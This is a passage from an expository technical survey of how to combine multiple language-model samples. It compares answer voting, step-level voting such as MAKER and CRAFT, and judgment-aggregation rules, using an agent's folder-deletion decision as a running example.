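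*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting makes a model less likely to be right. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics with plausible wrong options. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting "backfired" on a question if the 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

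Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 of the questions, registered predictions and thresholds, and then tested them on the other 151. Bahuguna predicted that voting would backfire on at least a third of those 151 questions, and it backfired on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Over all 198 questions, the rates were 56.6% and 65.7%.

Yet average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by 60 points on one where the right answer leads with 40%. Voting still helps a user who cares about the total score over many questions, but on a single question from this set, it is more likely to hurt than to help.

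Llama's result is weaker evidence because its accuracy with one sample was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both models are also far less capable than current ones, whose most common answer is correct more often. The study shows what happens when questions are too hard for the model, but it doesn't give a general failure rate for voting.

Trusting the vote only when the samples agree did not avoid the errors in Bahuguna's test. The rule accepted the leading answer of eight samples if at least 75% of them gave it, and otherwise took a vote of 64. It saved computation, but its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64. On questions where at least three quarters of all the samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

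### Why samples agree on wrong answers

More capable models can also agree almost unanimously on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 samples on GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the cases, and the answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those. Three Claude models showed similar overconfidence. In the extreme case, all 15 random samples and the greedy answer give the same wrong answer, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. The vote count then gives no sign of a problem.

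Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a fixed preference for one wrong answer is enough to explain agreement on wrong answers. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer, simulated independent votes with those frequencies, and compared the result with a held-out run. For the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in wrong runs on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of it. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people using their own prompts, which may explain part of the agreement that the simulation did not reproduce.

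Statistically independent samples can still contain the same mistake, because they all come from a model that tends to make it. Drawing more samples from the same model and prompt mostly gives a more precise estimate of that tendency.

Does longer reasoning help? Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which changes the output without changing the model's weights. The key measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer *a*, that chance is

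$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

Reasoning increased agreement among wrong answers in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. This hurts voting, which depends on wrong samples giving different answers. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On the maths set, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between a single sample's accuracy and 100%, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

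Voting improves accuracy less when the model is stronger. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains on modern models level off early and sometimes reverse at high sample counts, since one sample already solves most of the problems. Voting helps most on questions where samples disagree but the right answer is still the most common.

### Using the reasoning to weight votes

A system can use the reasoning to weight each answer without voting on the steps. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) weights each vote by the model's confidence in the tokens of its reasoning, and can drop the least confident samples. But when Althoubi later tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, the weighted vote never significantly beat the plain vote and almost always gave the same result. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*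 (2026) likewise found that, with 128 samples per question, this type of weighting rarely changed the outcome unless the system discarded most of the samples.

Weighting votes by confidence in the answer itself is no better, and Bahuguna's measurements suggest why. Qwen samples that disagreed with the leading answer typically favored their own answer over the next option by odds of at least 780 million to one. Among samples for the same question, correct ones were not detectably more confident than incorrect ones.

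#### Prefix consistency

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) instead test whether the model reaches the same answer when it rewrites the end of a sample. Their program cuts off each sample after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and compares the two answers. If they match, the answer gets full weight, and if they differ, both get a smaller weight.

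This works because right answers come back more often than wrong ones. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones. Let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be these two rates and $\pi$ the chance that a single sample is right. With only two possible answers, a changed answer adds the same weight to both sides and cancels out. The right answer therefore wins in the long run if $\pi r_C > (1 - \pi) r_W$, which means

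$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

A plain vote needs $\pi$ to be above 50%, while rates of 66% and 22% would lower the threshold to about 25%.

Across five models and four benchmarks, the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than the plain vote to come close to the plain vote's best accuracy, and up to 21 times fewer. It helped least where single samples were already nearly as accurate as the vote, and in one such case it used more tokens than plain voting.

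Prefix consistency measures how firmly the first three quarters of a chain lead to its answer. This is evidence about correctness, but it doesn't check what the steps assert. If a sample wrongly concludes early on that the backup skipped the folder, the rerun continues from text containing that error and will probably repeat the answer that follows from it.

#### Delegation

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* describes a method in which uncertain voters delegate their votes to others. It divides 128 samples into 16 groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer. The more a group's samples agree, the more of its vote it keeps. The rest goes to groups with similar reasoning, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Those groups keep and pass on shares in the same way until every vote has settled on an answer.

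In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated arguments, while the six had reasoned alike. So much of the majority's weight flowed to the minority that the right answer won by 8.94 votes to 7.06. A simplified model gives the condition for such a reversal. Let *k* of the *n* groups form the majority *A* and *m* the minority *B*. For each side, let *r* be the ratio of weight passed on to weight kept, and $\lambda$ the share of the passed-on weight that crosses to the other side. The minority wins if

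$$n(r_A\lambda_A - r_B\lambda_B) > k - m$$

In the philosophy question the left side was 5.43 and the majority's lead was 4.

On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, delegation raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B from 40.7% to 42.2%. Among the questions without a lopsided vote, it replaced a wrong majority answer with the right one 366 times and overruled a correct majority 185 times. It fails when the groups with the wrong answer are more confident, as in one engineering question.

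Delegation uses more of the reasoning than prefix consistency does, but only to measure how similar the samples are overall. Two samples may discuss the same request and the same backup in nearly the same words but disagree on whether the backup contains the folder. Their embeddings could be close even though that premise decides the case. The system still returns an answer without judging either premise.

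### A verdict without agreed reasons

The main objection to voting on final answers is that it produces a decision without agreed reasons. Suppose the system keeps the folder and the user asks why. The two samples that voted against deletion gave different reasons, and each reason was rejected by the other two samples. The system can show the user one sample's reasoning, but cannot honestly present that reasoning as the group's.

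The vote also gives full credit to answers that are right by luck. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) checked solutions by hand and found that correct answers with flawed steps are common across models and sampling methods. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models of that year on 32 questions chosen to provoke such answers. The rate of correct answers with flawed steps was 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions, but they show that a sample can vote for the right answer without a sound argument.

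Defenders of voting on final answers can reply that people often want only the answer. Someone who needs to know the income from the eggs doesn't need the samples to agree on how to derive $18, and a right answer is just as useful if two mistakes cancelled out. Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal is similar, since the defendant's claim to a new trial does not obviously depend on the judges agreeing on what the defect was.

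The reply is convincing when the question stands alone, but weaker when the user then asks about the premises. If the system takes separate answer votes among the same three samples on whether the deletion was authorised and whether a backup exists, it will answer yes to both, even though it has just refused to delete the folder. Each is an ordinary answer vote, but together they amount to issue-by-issue majority voting and produce the same contradiction.

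## The case for voting on reasoning steps

A step vote gives an agent findings that fit its answer, because the answer follows from the premises that the samples accept. With the three folder samples, the agent would delete the folder and could tell the user that the request covered it and that a backup exists. According to Pettit, deciding this way also lets others hold a group to its reasons. A step vote also makes use of samples with wrong answers. If a sample has nine correct steps and one mistake, an answer vote usually counts it as one wrong vote, while a step vote still counts the nine correct steps.

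Some systems vote while the model is generating, so that each step starts from the winner of the previous vote. Others let every sample finish and then look for steps that several samples share. In grading, a panel of models often votes on a list of claims that people wrote in advance.

### Voting while the model generates

The benefit of correcting errors at each step is clearest in long tasks. A model that gets 1% of its steps wrong makes its first mistake after about 100 steps on average, so it has practically no chance of finishing a million steps without one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed more than a million steps without an error. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without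 placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

MAKER treats each move as a separate task. The prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program draws samples until one response has *k* more votes than any other. It then puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move, but not the reasoning behind it. It also discards responses that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are signs of confused reasoning.

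To see how large the lead *k* must be, let *p* be the chance that a sample gives the right move, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong samples give the same wrong move. Suppose the right move wins after *a* wrong votes and $a + k$ right ones. Any particular order of those votes has probability $p^{a+k}(1-p)^a$. If every right vote became a wrong one and vice versa, the wrong move would win, and the probability would be $p^a(1-p)^{a+k}$. The first is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as large as the second, whatever the value of *a*. The odds in favour of the right move are therefore also $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ to one, and the chance that it wins is

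$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A task of *s* steps succeeds only if the vote at every step is correct, so its chance of success is $p_{\text{step}}^s$. With *p* at 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing a million moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. Each extra vote required makes an error at any step about 99 times less likely, so a task can be about 99 times as long with the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

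This two-way race favors the correct move only if *p* is above one half. If the wrong move is more likely, requiring a larger lead makes it more certain to win, just as an answer vote converges on the model's most probable answer even if that answer is wrong.

### Why short steps are cheaper

A system could instead vote on blocks of *m* moves, counting two samples as votes for the same block only if all their moves match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate the cost by assuming that only two versions of a block get enough votes to matter. One is the correct block, with probability $p^m$, and the other is a block with one particular mistake, with probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. Together they account for a share $p^{m-1}$ of the samples, and the rest are wasted.

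If one step costs *c* to generate, a sample of a block costs $cm$, and a useful vote costs $cm/p^{m-1}$ on average. Each useful vote increases the right block's lead by $2p - 1$ on average, so it takes about $k/(2p-1)$ useful votes to build a lead of *k*. There are $s/m$ blocks, which gives a total cost of about

$$\frac{s}{m} \cdot \frac{cm}{p^{m-1}} \cdot \frac{k}{2p-1} = \frac{csk}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}$$

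The compute required therefore grows as $p^{-m}$. With *p* at 99% and the same lead, blocks of 100 moves take about 2.7 times as much compute as single moves, and blocks of 1,000 moves take about 23,000 times as much. Longer blocks need a slightly smaller lead because there are fewer votes to win, but this saves little compute.

This result favours voting on steps over voting on whole sequences of moves. It doesn't count against voting on answers, because the final position in the Towers of Hanoi is known from the start, so there is no unknown answer to vote on. Longer chains of reasoning have more chances to go wrong, but when a question has a short answer, samples can take different steps and still give the same answer, as two did in the egg problem.

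### A million moves without an error

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning mode. They estimated its error rate on a random sample of steps and calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give at least a 95% chance of success. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After the first three rounds of votes, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so those rounds accounted for nearly all the cost. A simpler rule, under which the first response to get three votes wins, would also have made no errors.

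The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, which was nearly true. When the model attempted the same 10,000 random steps twice, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more than the one or two times the formula predicts. Discarding long and badly formatted responses removed some of these double errors. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

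The move at step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some samples read the list the wrong way round. They moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which lay under ten smaller disks. One group of these samples wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and another at the end. The program compared the resulting positions as well as the moves, so it counted the two groups as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have counted their votes together, and the wrong move would have been more likely to win.

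The experiment shows that voting can make a model very reliable at carrying out a plan it is given. The prompt contained a strategy that fixed every move, and the designers had already decided what counted as a step. In a preliminary extension, the system also votes on how to split a problem into smaller ones. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied all of the test pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% of the six-digit pairs. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether most important problems can be divided into steps simple enough for this method.

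### How the order of votes changes the result

A group can avoid contradictions by voting on propositions one at a time and letting earlier decisions constrain later ones. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this rule "priority to the past". If the propositions the group has already accepted imply the new one or its negation, the group accepts what they imply. Otherwise, it follows its vote. The result is always consistent, because each accepted proposition either follows from the earlier ones or is compatible with them.

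*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* describes Peleg and Zamir's version of this procedure, which a program can run. For each issue, the program checks whether a "yes" or a "no" would contradict the earlier verdicts, and it takes a majority vote only if neither would.

MAKER has no such check. It gives the model the position that won the vote and relies on the model to continue from there. This is enough for the puzzle, because the position of the disks contains everything the earlier moves have settled. In a legal or medical case, a sample could contradict or fail to use an earlier finding in its prompt. A system that must guarantee consistency therefore needs to check the logic separately.

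Checking the logic doesn't remove the effect of order, which the folder example has already shown. The result depends on which issue comes last:

| Issues the samples vote on | Issue that follows by logic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, reversible | May delete | Delete, as authorised and reversible |
| Authorised, may delete | Reversible | Keep, as authorised but irreversible |
| Reversible, may delete | Authorised | Keep, as reversible but unauthorised |

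In each row, the group follows its majority on two issues and overrules it on the third. The three results match the judgment sets of samples 1, 2 and 3, so choosing the order here amounts to choosing a sample. *The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2011) shows that, in general, a consistent set can result from some order if and only if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same issues and at least one more.

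List calls a procedure weakly path-dependent if two orders can give different results, and strongly path-dependent if one order can lead the group to accept a proposition and another to accept its negation. The folder case is strongly path-dependent. A two-thirds threshold can produce the weak kind, as in the earlier case where 70% of samples accepted each premise but only 40% accepted both. A group that starts with the premises must then accept "P and Q", which leads to deletion, while one that starts with "P and Q" leaves it open and reaches no decision. List proves that path dependence is unavoidable if such a procedure must handle every profile, treat all members alike and always return a complete set of verdicts.

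Whoever sets the order can therefore change the result without changing any votes. List finds it most reasonable to give earlier decisions priority when the order reflects which claims support which, or when reversing a decision would be costly. The first reason favours settling authorisation and reversibility before deciding on the deletion. The second applies to an agent that has already acted on a verdict. Neither reason justifies keeping whatever order a sample uses, since a model may generate its answer first and supporting reasons afterwards. List also mentions the opposite rule, under which the group keeps its newest verdict and revises older ones, so a system following it would have to reopen settled steps.

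Sequential voting can even overrule a view that every sample shares, as Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) point out in *Unanimity Overruled*. This can happen whenever a group ranks four or more options. Suppose that three samples rank four plans, from best to worst, as ABCD, DABC and CDAB. All three put A above B. But if the system votes first on B against C, then on C against D, and then on D against A, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by two votes to one. The system must then rank B above A.

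### Looking for shared steps in finished samples

When a system votes after generation, the samples don't influence one another, and the program has to find what they have in common. An early example is stepwise self-consistency, which Zhao, Rong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Stepwise Self-Consistent Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. It relies on the idea that correct solutions to a hard problem tend to pass through the same key results, while mistakes vary.

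The system samples five solutions, each ending with a list of its intermediate results. The program finds results that appear in more than one solution and keeps those furthest along. The model then checks these results, and the ones that pass go into the prompt for the next five solutions. After at most four rounds, the system takes a majority vote on the final answers.

On the 1,324 problems at the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-3.5 reached 27.4% accuracy with the method, using at most 20 solutions per problem, compared with 20.2% with an answer vote over 20 samples. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting on steps, because the method also had the model check results and let later solutions build on earlier ones, while the answer vote did neither.

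CRAFT, which Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, uses shared steps to write an entirely new solution, with the aim of improving the reasoning as well as the answer. Ling and colleagues first tested whether knowing the right answer helps a model judge reasoning. Four models looked for mistakes in worked solutions, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. A system that gets the right answer by vote therefore can't count on that answer to reveal which of its reasoning steps are wrong.

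CRAFT has three stages:

1. The system draws five solutions and finds the words that appear in at least 30% of their steps. It drops any step that has unusually little vocabulary in common with this list.
2. For each solution, the model reports which steps depend on which others and how confident it is in each link. The program merges the five sets of links into one graph and removes links with too little support.
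3. The model writes a new solution one step at a time, following the graph from the premises to the conclusion.

The vote takes place in the second stage. A link *e* in solution *S* gets a weight $W_S(e)$ between 0 and 1, of which 70% comes from the model's confidence and 30% from the words that the two steps share. If a solution lacks the link, the weight is 0. The link stays in the graph if

$$W(e) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_S W_S(e) \geq 0.3$$

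A link that appears in only one solution has a $W(e)$ of at most 0.2, so it never survives. But two strong links are enough, so a step can survive with support from only two of the five solutions. This rule can accept two steps that contradict each other, unlike the majority vote in the courtroom example, and the model then has to detect the conflict when it writes the new solution.

### How much of CRAFT's gain comes from voting

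Ling and colleagues compared CRAFT with self-consistency on four sets of about 500 problems each. In FLD and ProofWriter, the model must decide whether facts and rules prove or disprove a statement. Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench contain competition maths. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last two columns come from a separate comparison, in which the full system scored slightly differently.

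| Model and problems | Self-consistency, 10 samples | CRAFT, 5 samples | Second comparison: 5 samples | Second comparison: 1 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 78.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, ProofWriter | 87.0 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Omni-MATH | 48.8 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, OlympiadBench | 57.6 | 63.2 | 60.6 | 58.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
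| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, ProofWriter | 61.0 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Omni-MATH | 55.1 | 59.3 | 62.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, OlympiadBench | 63.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 73.8 |

CRAFT was more accurate than self-consistency in seven of the eight cases, though its lead on Omni-MATH with Gemini could be due to chance (p = 0.13). It draws fewer samples but makes about 18 calls to the model per problem, because it also builds the graph and writes the new solution.

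Much of CRAFT's gain doesn't come from voting. With only one sample, and so no vote, it still matched or beat self-consistency in six of the eight cases. Going from one sample to five added 0.8 to 6.1 points in seven cases and subtracted 0.6 points in the other. The rest of the gain probably comes from rewriting the solution step by step and from extra checks. On ProofWriter, where the gain was largest, the model tries again to prove the statement after writing the solution, and this can reverse the verdict.

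The prompt for the new solution can also include the result of an answer vote. In maths problems, it includes the majority answer and a warning that the samples may share a mistake. In logic problems, the prompt for the last step includes the majority verdict and a similar warning. Some configurations also tell the model to write reasoning that leads to the majority's conclusion. CRAFT therefore combines a step vote with an answer vote, and its scores don't measure their effects separately.

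The shared steps support deleting the folder, but the majority answer is to keep it. A model given the warning should follow the steps and delete the folder, while a model given the stronger instruction should keep it and find reasons to do so. In the second case, the system would lose the main advantage of a step vote, because the reasons would no longer determine the answer.

Ling and colleagues also warn that CRAFT can keep a wrong step that many samples share and drop the correct one that only a single sample found. They expect more samples to reduce this problem but not remove it. More samples help if the agreement was a coincidence, but not if the wrong step is the model's most likely one.

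### Which steps count as the same?

The main practical obstacle to a step vote is matching steps across samples. Judges in a contract case all rule on the same premises, but two samples can split the same problem into different steps, or put the same steps in a different order or in different words.

MAKER avoids the problem because all the samples in a vote start from the same position and answer in the same format, so the program can look for exact matches. Stepwise self-consistency compares how often each word or symbol appears in two results and treats them as the same only if their similarity is above 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. This test can miss equivalent results, such as $\sin 2x = 2\sin x\cos x$ and $\sin x\cos x = \frac{1}{2}\sin 2x$, which don't contain the same symbols in the same proportions.

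An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how large this loss is. They wrote 100 hard trigonometry problems and awarded points for correct intermediate results. With automatic matching, their method scored 34% more points than self-consistency. When human experts picked out the matching results instead, it scored nearly three times as many points as self-consistency. Both versions could look up trigonometric identities in a database, so the database doesn't explain the difference between them. But experts who pick out matches may also notice which results are promising, which may explain part of the improvement.

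Looser matching can match a claim with its opposite. CRAFT's list of shared words leaves out "not" and "no", so its first filter gives nearly the same score to "the backup contains the folder" and "the backup does not contain the folder". When Ling and colleagues used embeddings instead of shared words, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points in some cases and fell by up to 3.8 in others. They also found that three models were about equally good at identifying which steps in a solution depend on which others, but merging CRAFT's graphs requires a different skill, recognising the same claim in two separate solutions.

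Even with perfect matching, the program would have to decide how to count a premise that a sample skips. Suppose that sample 2 finds no backup and stops there, since that rules out deletion, and sample 3 stops once it finds that the request covers a different directory. Only samples 1 and 3 have then given a verdict on authorisation, and only samples 1 and 2 on the backup, so both votes are tied at one to one. If a missing verdict counts as a "no", both premises fail and the agent keeps the folder. If the program prompts samples 2 and 3 for their missing verdicts, both premises may pass and the agent deletes it. The result can therefore depend on how thoroughly the samples cover the remaining premises once their answers are settled.

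In CRAFT, a solution that omits a link adds nothing to the link's weight, so omission counts against the link. This second stage removed 35% to 70% of the steps left after the first filter, depending on the model and the problems. On logic problems, GPT-5.4-nano lost more steps than Gemini because its five solutions agreed less often on how to divide up the same proof. Some of the removed steps may have been correct, but the other solutions had combined them or left them out.

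### Voting on a fixed list of claims

The matching problem disappears if every voter receives the same list of claims. Benchmarks that use language models as graders often work this way. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts divide each reference answer into assertions, which are single claims that a response either makes or doesn't. The professional-knowledge part of the benchmark has 120 questions and 5,414 assertions, or about 45 per question.

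Three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, separately decide whether a response makes each assertion, and the majority verdict counts. The score is the share of assertions that pass. The judges don't see the original files, because the experts have already checked the assertions against those files. Each judge only has to compare a response with an assertion, which is much easier than answering the question.

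The panel gives fairly stable results. When Shaik and colleagues graded the same responses several times, the scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 percentage points. Asking the AI systems the same questions again caused more variation. Stable verdicts can still be wrong if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

A score that only counts assertions cannot contradict the verdicts it is based on. But the discursive dilemma returns if a response must satisfy every assertion to pass. Suppose a response has 45 assertions to meet and each of the three judges rejects a different one. Each judge would fail the response for meeting only 44. Yet every assertion has at least two votes, so the panel accepts all 45 and the response passes. The three workers who voted on the safety device faced the same problem.

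A fixed list also gives power to whoever writes it. Shaik and colleagues found that experts wrote correct answers reliably but needed several attempts to produce assertions that a model could grade. Some assertions were repetitive or ambiguous, and others combined several claims. Repeating an assertion counts the same point twice, and combining claims can change the result of a vote, as happens when "authorised and reversible" becomes a single premise for the folder.

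An agent could use the same method when its instructions already state the premises. Before a deletion, the system would ask every sample whether the user has authorised it and whether the agent can reverse it, and ordinary code would apply the rule to the majority answer to each question. This requires no matching, and no sample can skip a premise. The method is harder to use for open questions, where nobody knows in advance which premises will matter. A system could take a list of premises from one batch of samples and have a second batch vote on it, but the first batch would then determine which premises the second could vote on.

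## The case for choosing a whole consistent set

Whole-set selection treats each complete, consistent set of verdicts as one candidate and picks a winner. The folder case has four candidates: the deletion is both authorised and reversible, so the agent may go ahead; it is only authorised; it is only reversible; or it is neither. Each candidate satisfies the connection rule, so an agent that later reads the winning set in its log will find reasons that fit its decision.

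This approach gives up issuewise independence to use the samples' verdicts on the premises and the conclusion together. Nobody has to decide in advance which claims are premises. The result also stays consistent when the premises constrain one another, which isn't always true of a step vote. Suppose a disk has room for only two of three backups, and each of three samples finds a different pair complete. Every backup then wins two votes to one, but all three can't be complete. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, point out that a majority vote on the premises, like any other majority vote, is guaranteed to be consistent only if the constraints break down into conditions on at most two issues each.

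### The most common set

In the simplest version, which Dietrich and List call global plurality, the group adopts the complete set that the most members submitted. The winner is always a set that some sample produced, so it is as consistent as that sample, and the system can show the user the reasoning behind it. With the three folder samples, however, each set gets one vote, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

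Ties become more common as the number of issues grows, because two samples support the same candidate only if they agree on every issue. If a sample is right about each premise 90% of the time, independently, it gets all of ten premises right 35% of the time and all of fifty right 0.5% of the time. The correct set may then appear once or not at all.

Global plurality also gives no weight to near agreement. Suppose a deletion requires five conditions to hold. Two of seven samples reject all five conditions, and the other five samples each reject only one, different in each case. Global plurality selects the set that rejects every condition, because two samples share it and no other set appears more than once, even though four of the seven samples accept each condition.

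### The set with the fewest disagreements

A distance-based rule gives credit for partial agreement. The Hamming distance $H(J, J_i)$ between two judgment sets is the number of issues on which they differ. The rule picks the consistent set with the smallest total distance from the samples:

$$\arg\min_{J \in \mathcal{J}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(J, J_i)$$

In the five-condition case, a set that rejects just one condition disagrees with the samples 16 times in total, and the set that rejects all five disagrees 20 times.

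In the folder case, "both" differs from "only authorised" on two issues, reversibility and the deletion itself. It also differs from "only reversible" on two, authorisation and the deletion. "Only authorised" and "only reversible" differ on both premises. The table gives the total disagreements for three profiles, with the number of samples holding "both", "only authorised" and "only reversible" in brackets, in that order.

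| Candidate set | Three samples (1, 1, 1) | Seven samples (3, 2, 2) | Five samples (1, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, so delete | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Only authorised, so keep | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Only reversible, so keep | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Neither, so keep | 5 | 13 | 7 |

With three samples, three sets tie for the fewest disagreements. With seven, "both" has the fewest, at eight: none with the three samples that hold it and two with each of the other four. The agent therefore deletes the folder, as it would after a step vote. With five samples, the two sets that accept one premise tie at six and "both" has eight, so the agent keeps the folder, as it would after an answer vote. In all three profiles, a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the deletion. The distance rule can therefore match either the step vote or the answer vote, depending on the size of the majorities.

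A short test shows when it accepts the conclusion. Let $a_j$ be the number of samples that accept premise *j*, and *c* the number that accept the conclusion. The closest alternative to accepting everything is to reject one premise and the conclusion with it. Accepting those two claims produces $(n - a_j) + (n - c)$ disagreements, and rejecting them produces $a_j + c$. The rule therefore accepts the conclusion exactly when, for every premise,

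$$a_j + c > n$$

In the seven-sample profile, each premise has five votes and the conclusion has three. Five plus three is more than seven, so the test passes. In the five-sample profile, three plus one is less than five, so it fails. If no sample accepts the conclusion, *c* is zero and the test always fails. The three workers who unanimously opposed giving up their pay rise would therefore keep it under this rule, although they would lose it under a step vote.

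When the issue-by-issue majority is consistent, the distance rule returns that set, as Endriss and colleagues note, because no other set has fewer disagreements on any issue. The rule can therefore return a set that no sample submitted. If a deletion requires three conditions and each of three samples accepts a different one, the majority rejects all three. That set has three disagreements with the samples in total, while each sample's own set has four. The system then has no single chain of reasoning to show for its verdict. A programmer who wants one can restrict the candidates to sets that samples submitted.

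### How much the conclusion should count

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, place the step vote, the distance rule and the answer vote on one scale. They use the seven-member profile for a city council that may build a harbor if and only if there is enough demand and a nearby marine reserve would not suffer. Their rule multiplies every disagreement about the conclusion by a weight *t*, and it accepts the conclusion when, for every premise,

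$$(2a_j - n) + t(2c - n) > 0$$

When *t* is zero, only the premises count and the rule is a step vote. When *t* is one, it is the plain distance rule. As *t* grows without limit, the rule comes to give the same conclusion as the answer vote. For the seven samples, the left side of the inequality is $3 - t$, so the agent deletes the folder if *t* is below three. For the five samples, it is $1 - 3t$, so the agent deletes the folder only if *t* is below one third. The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a "no", which is a sensible default before an irreversible action. The three original samples tie under the plain distance rule, so the agent would leave the folder in place.

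Choosing a weight for the conclusion is therefore a way of choosing between steps and answers. A programmer can make this choice by accident. If the list of issues contains the conclusion in four different wordings, each disagreement about it counts four times, which has the same effect as setting *t* to four. The seven samples then produce a decision to keep the folder. The rule's result depends on how often each claim appears in the list, though not on which claims are called premises.

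Hartmann and colleagues also ask how reliable each weight is. In their model, every voter judges each premise correctly with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and then draws the conclusion by logic. If there are two premises and both are true, then as the group grows, the share of voters who accept each premise approaches *p* and the share who accept both approaches $p^2$. The distance rule then reaches the true conclusion if $p + p^2 > 1$, or *p* above about 0.618. The step vote needs only $p > 0.5$, while the answer vote needs $p^2 > 0.5$, or *p* above about 0.707. By the same reasoning, with ten premises *p* must be above about 0.84 under the distance rule and 0.93 under the answer vote. If a premise is false, all three methods reject the conclusion in a large enough group, as long as *p* is above 0.5.

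These results don't support using the plain distance rule in large groups. Hartmann and colleagues recommend giving the conclusion little weight, except in small groups of barely competent voters, where a majority can easily accept a false premise by chance. They also tested a case in which wrongly accepting the conclusion is worse than wrongly rejecting it. With eleven voters, a *p* of 70% and a 70% chance that each premise is true, giving the conclusion more weight still lowered the expected score. But the calculation assumes that voters are equally good at every premise, and a language model may get one particular premise wrong most of the time.

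### The cost of finding the closest set

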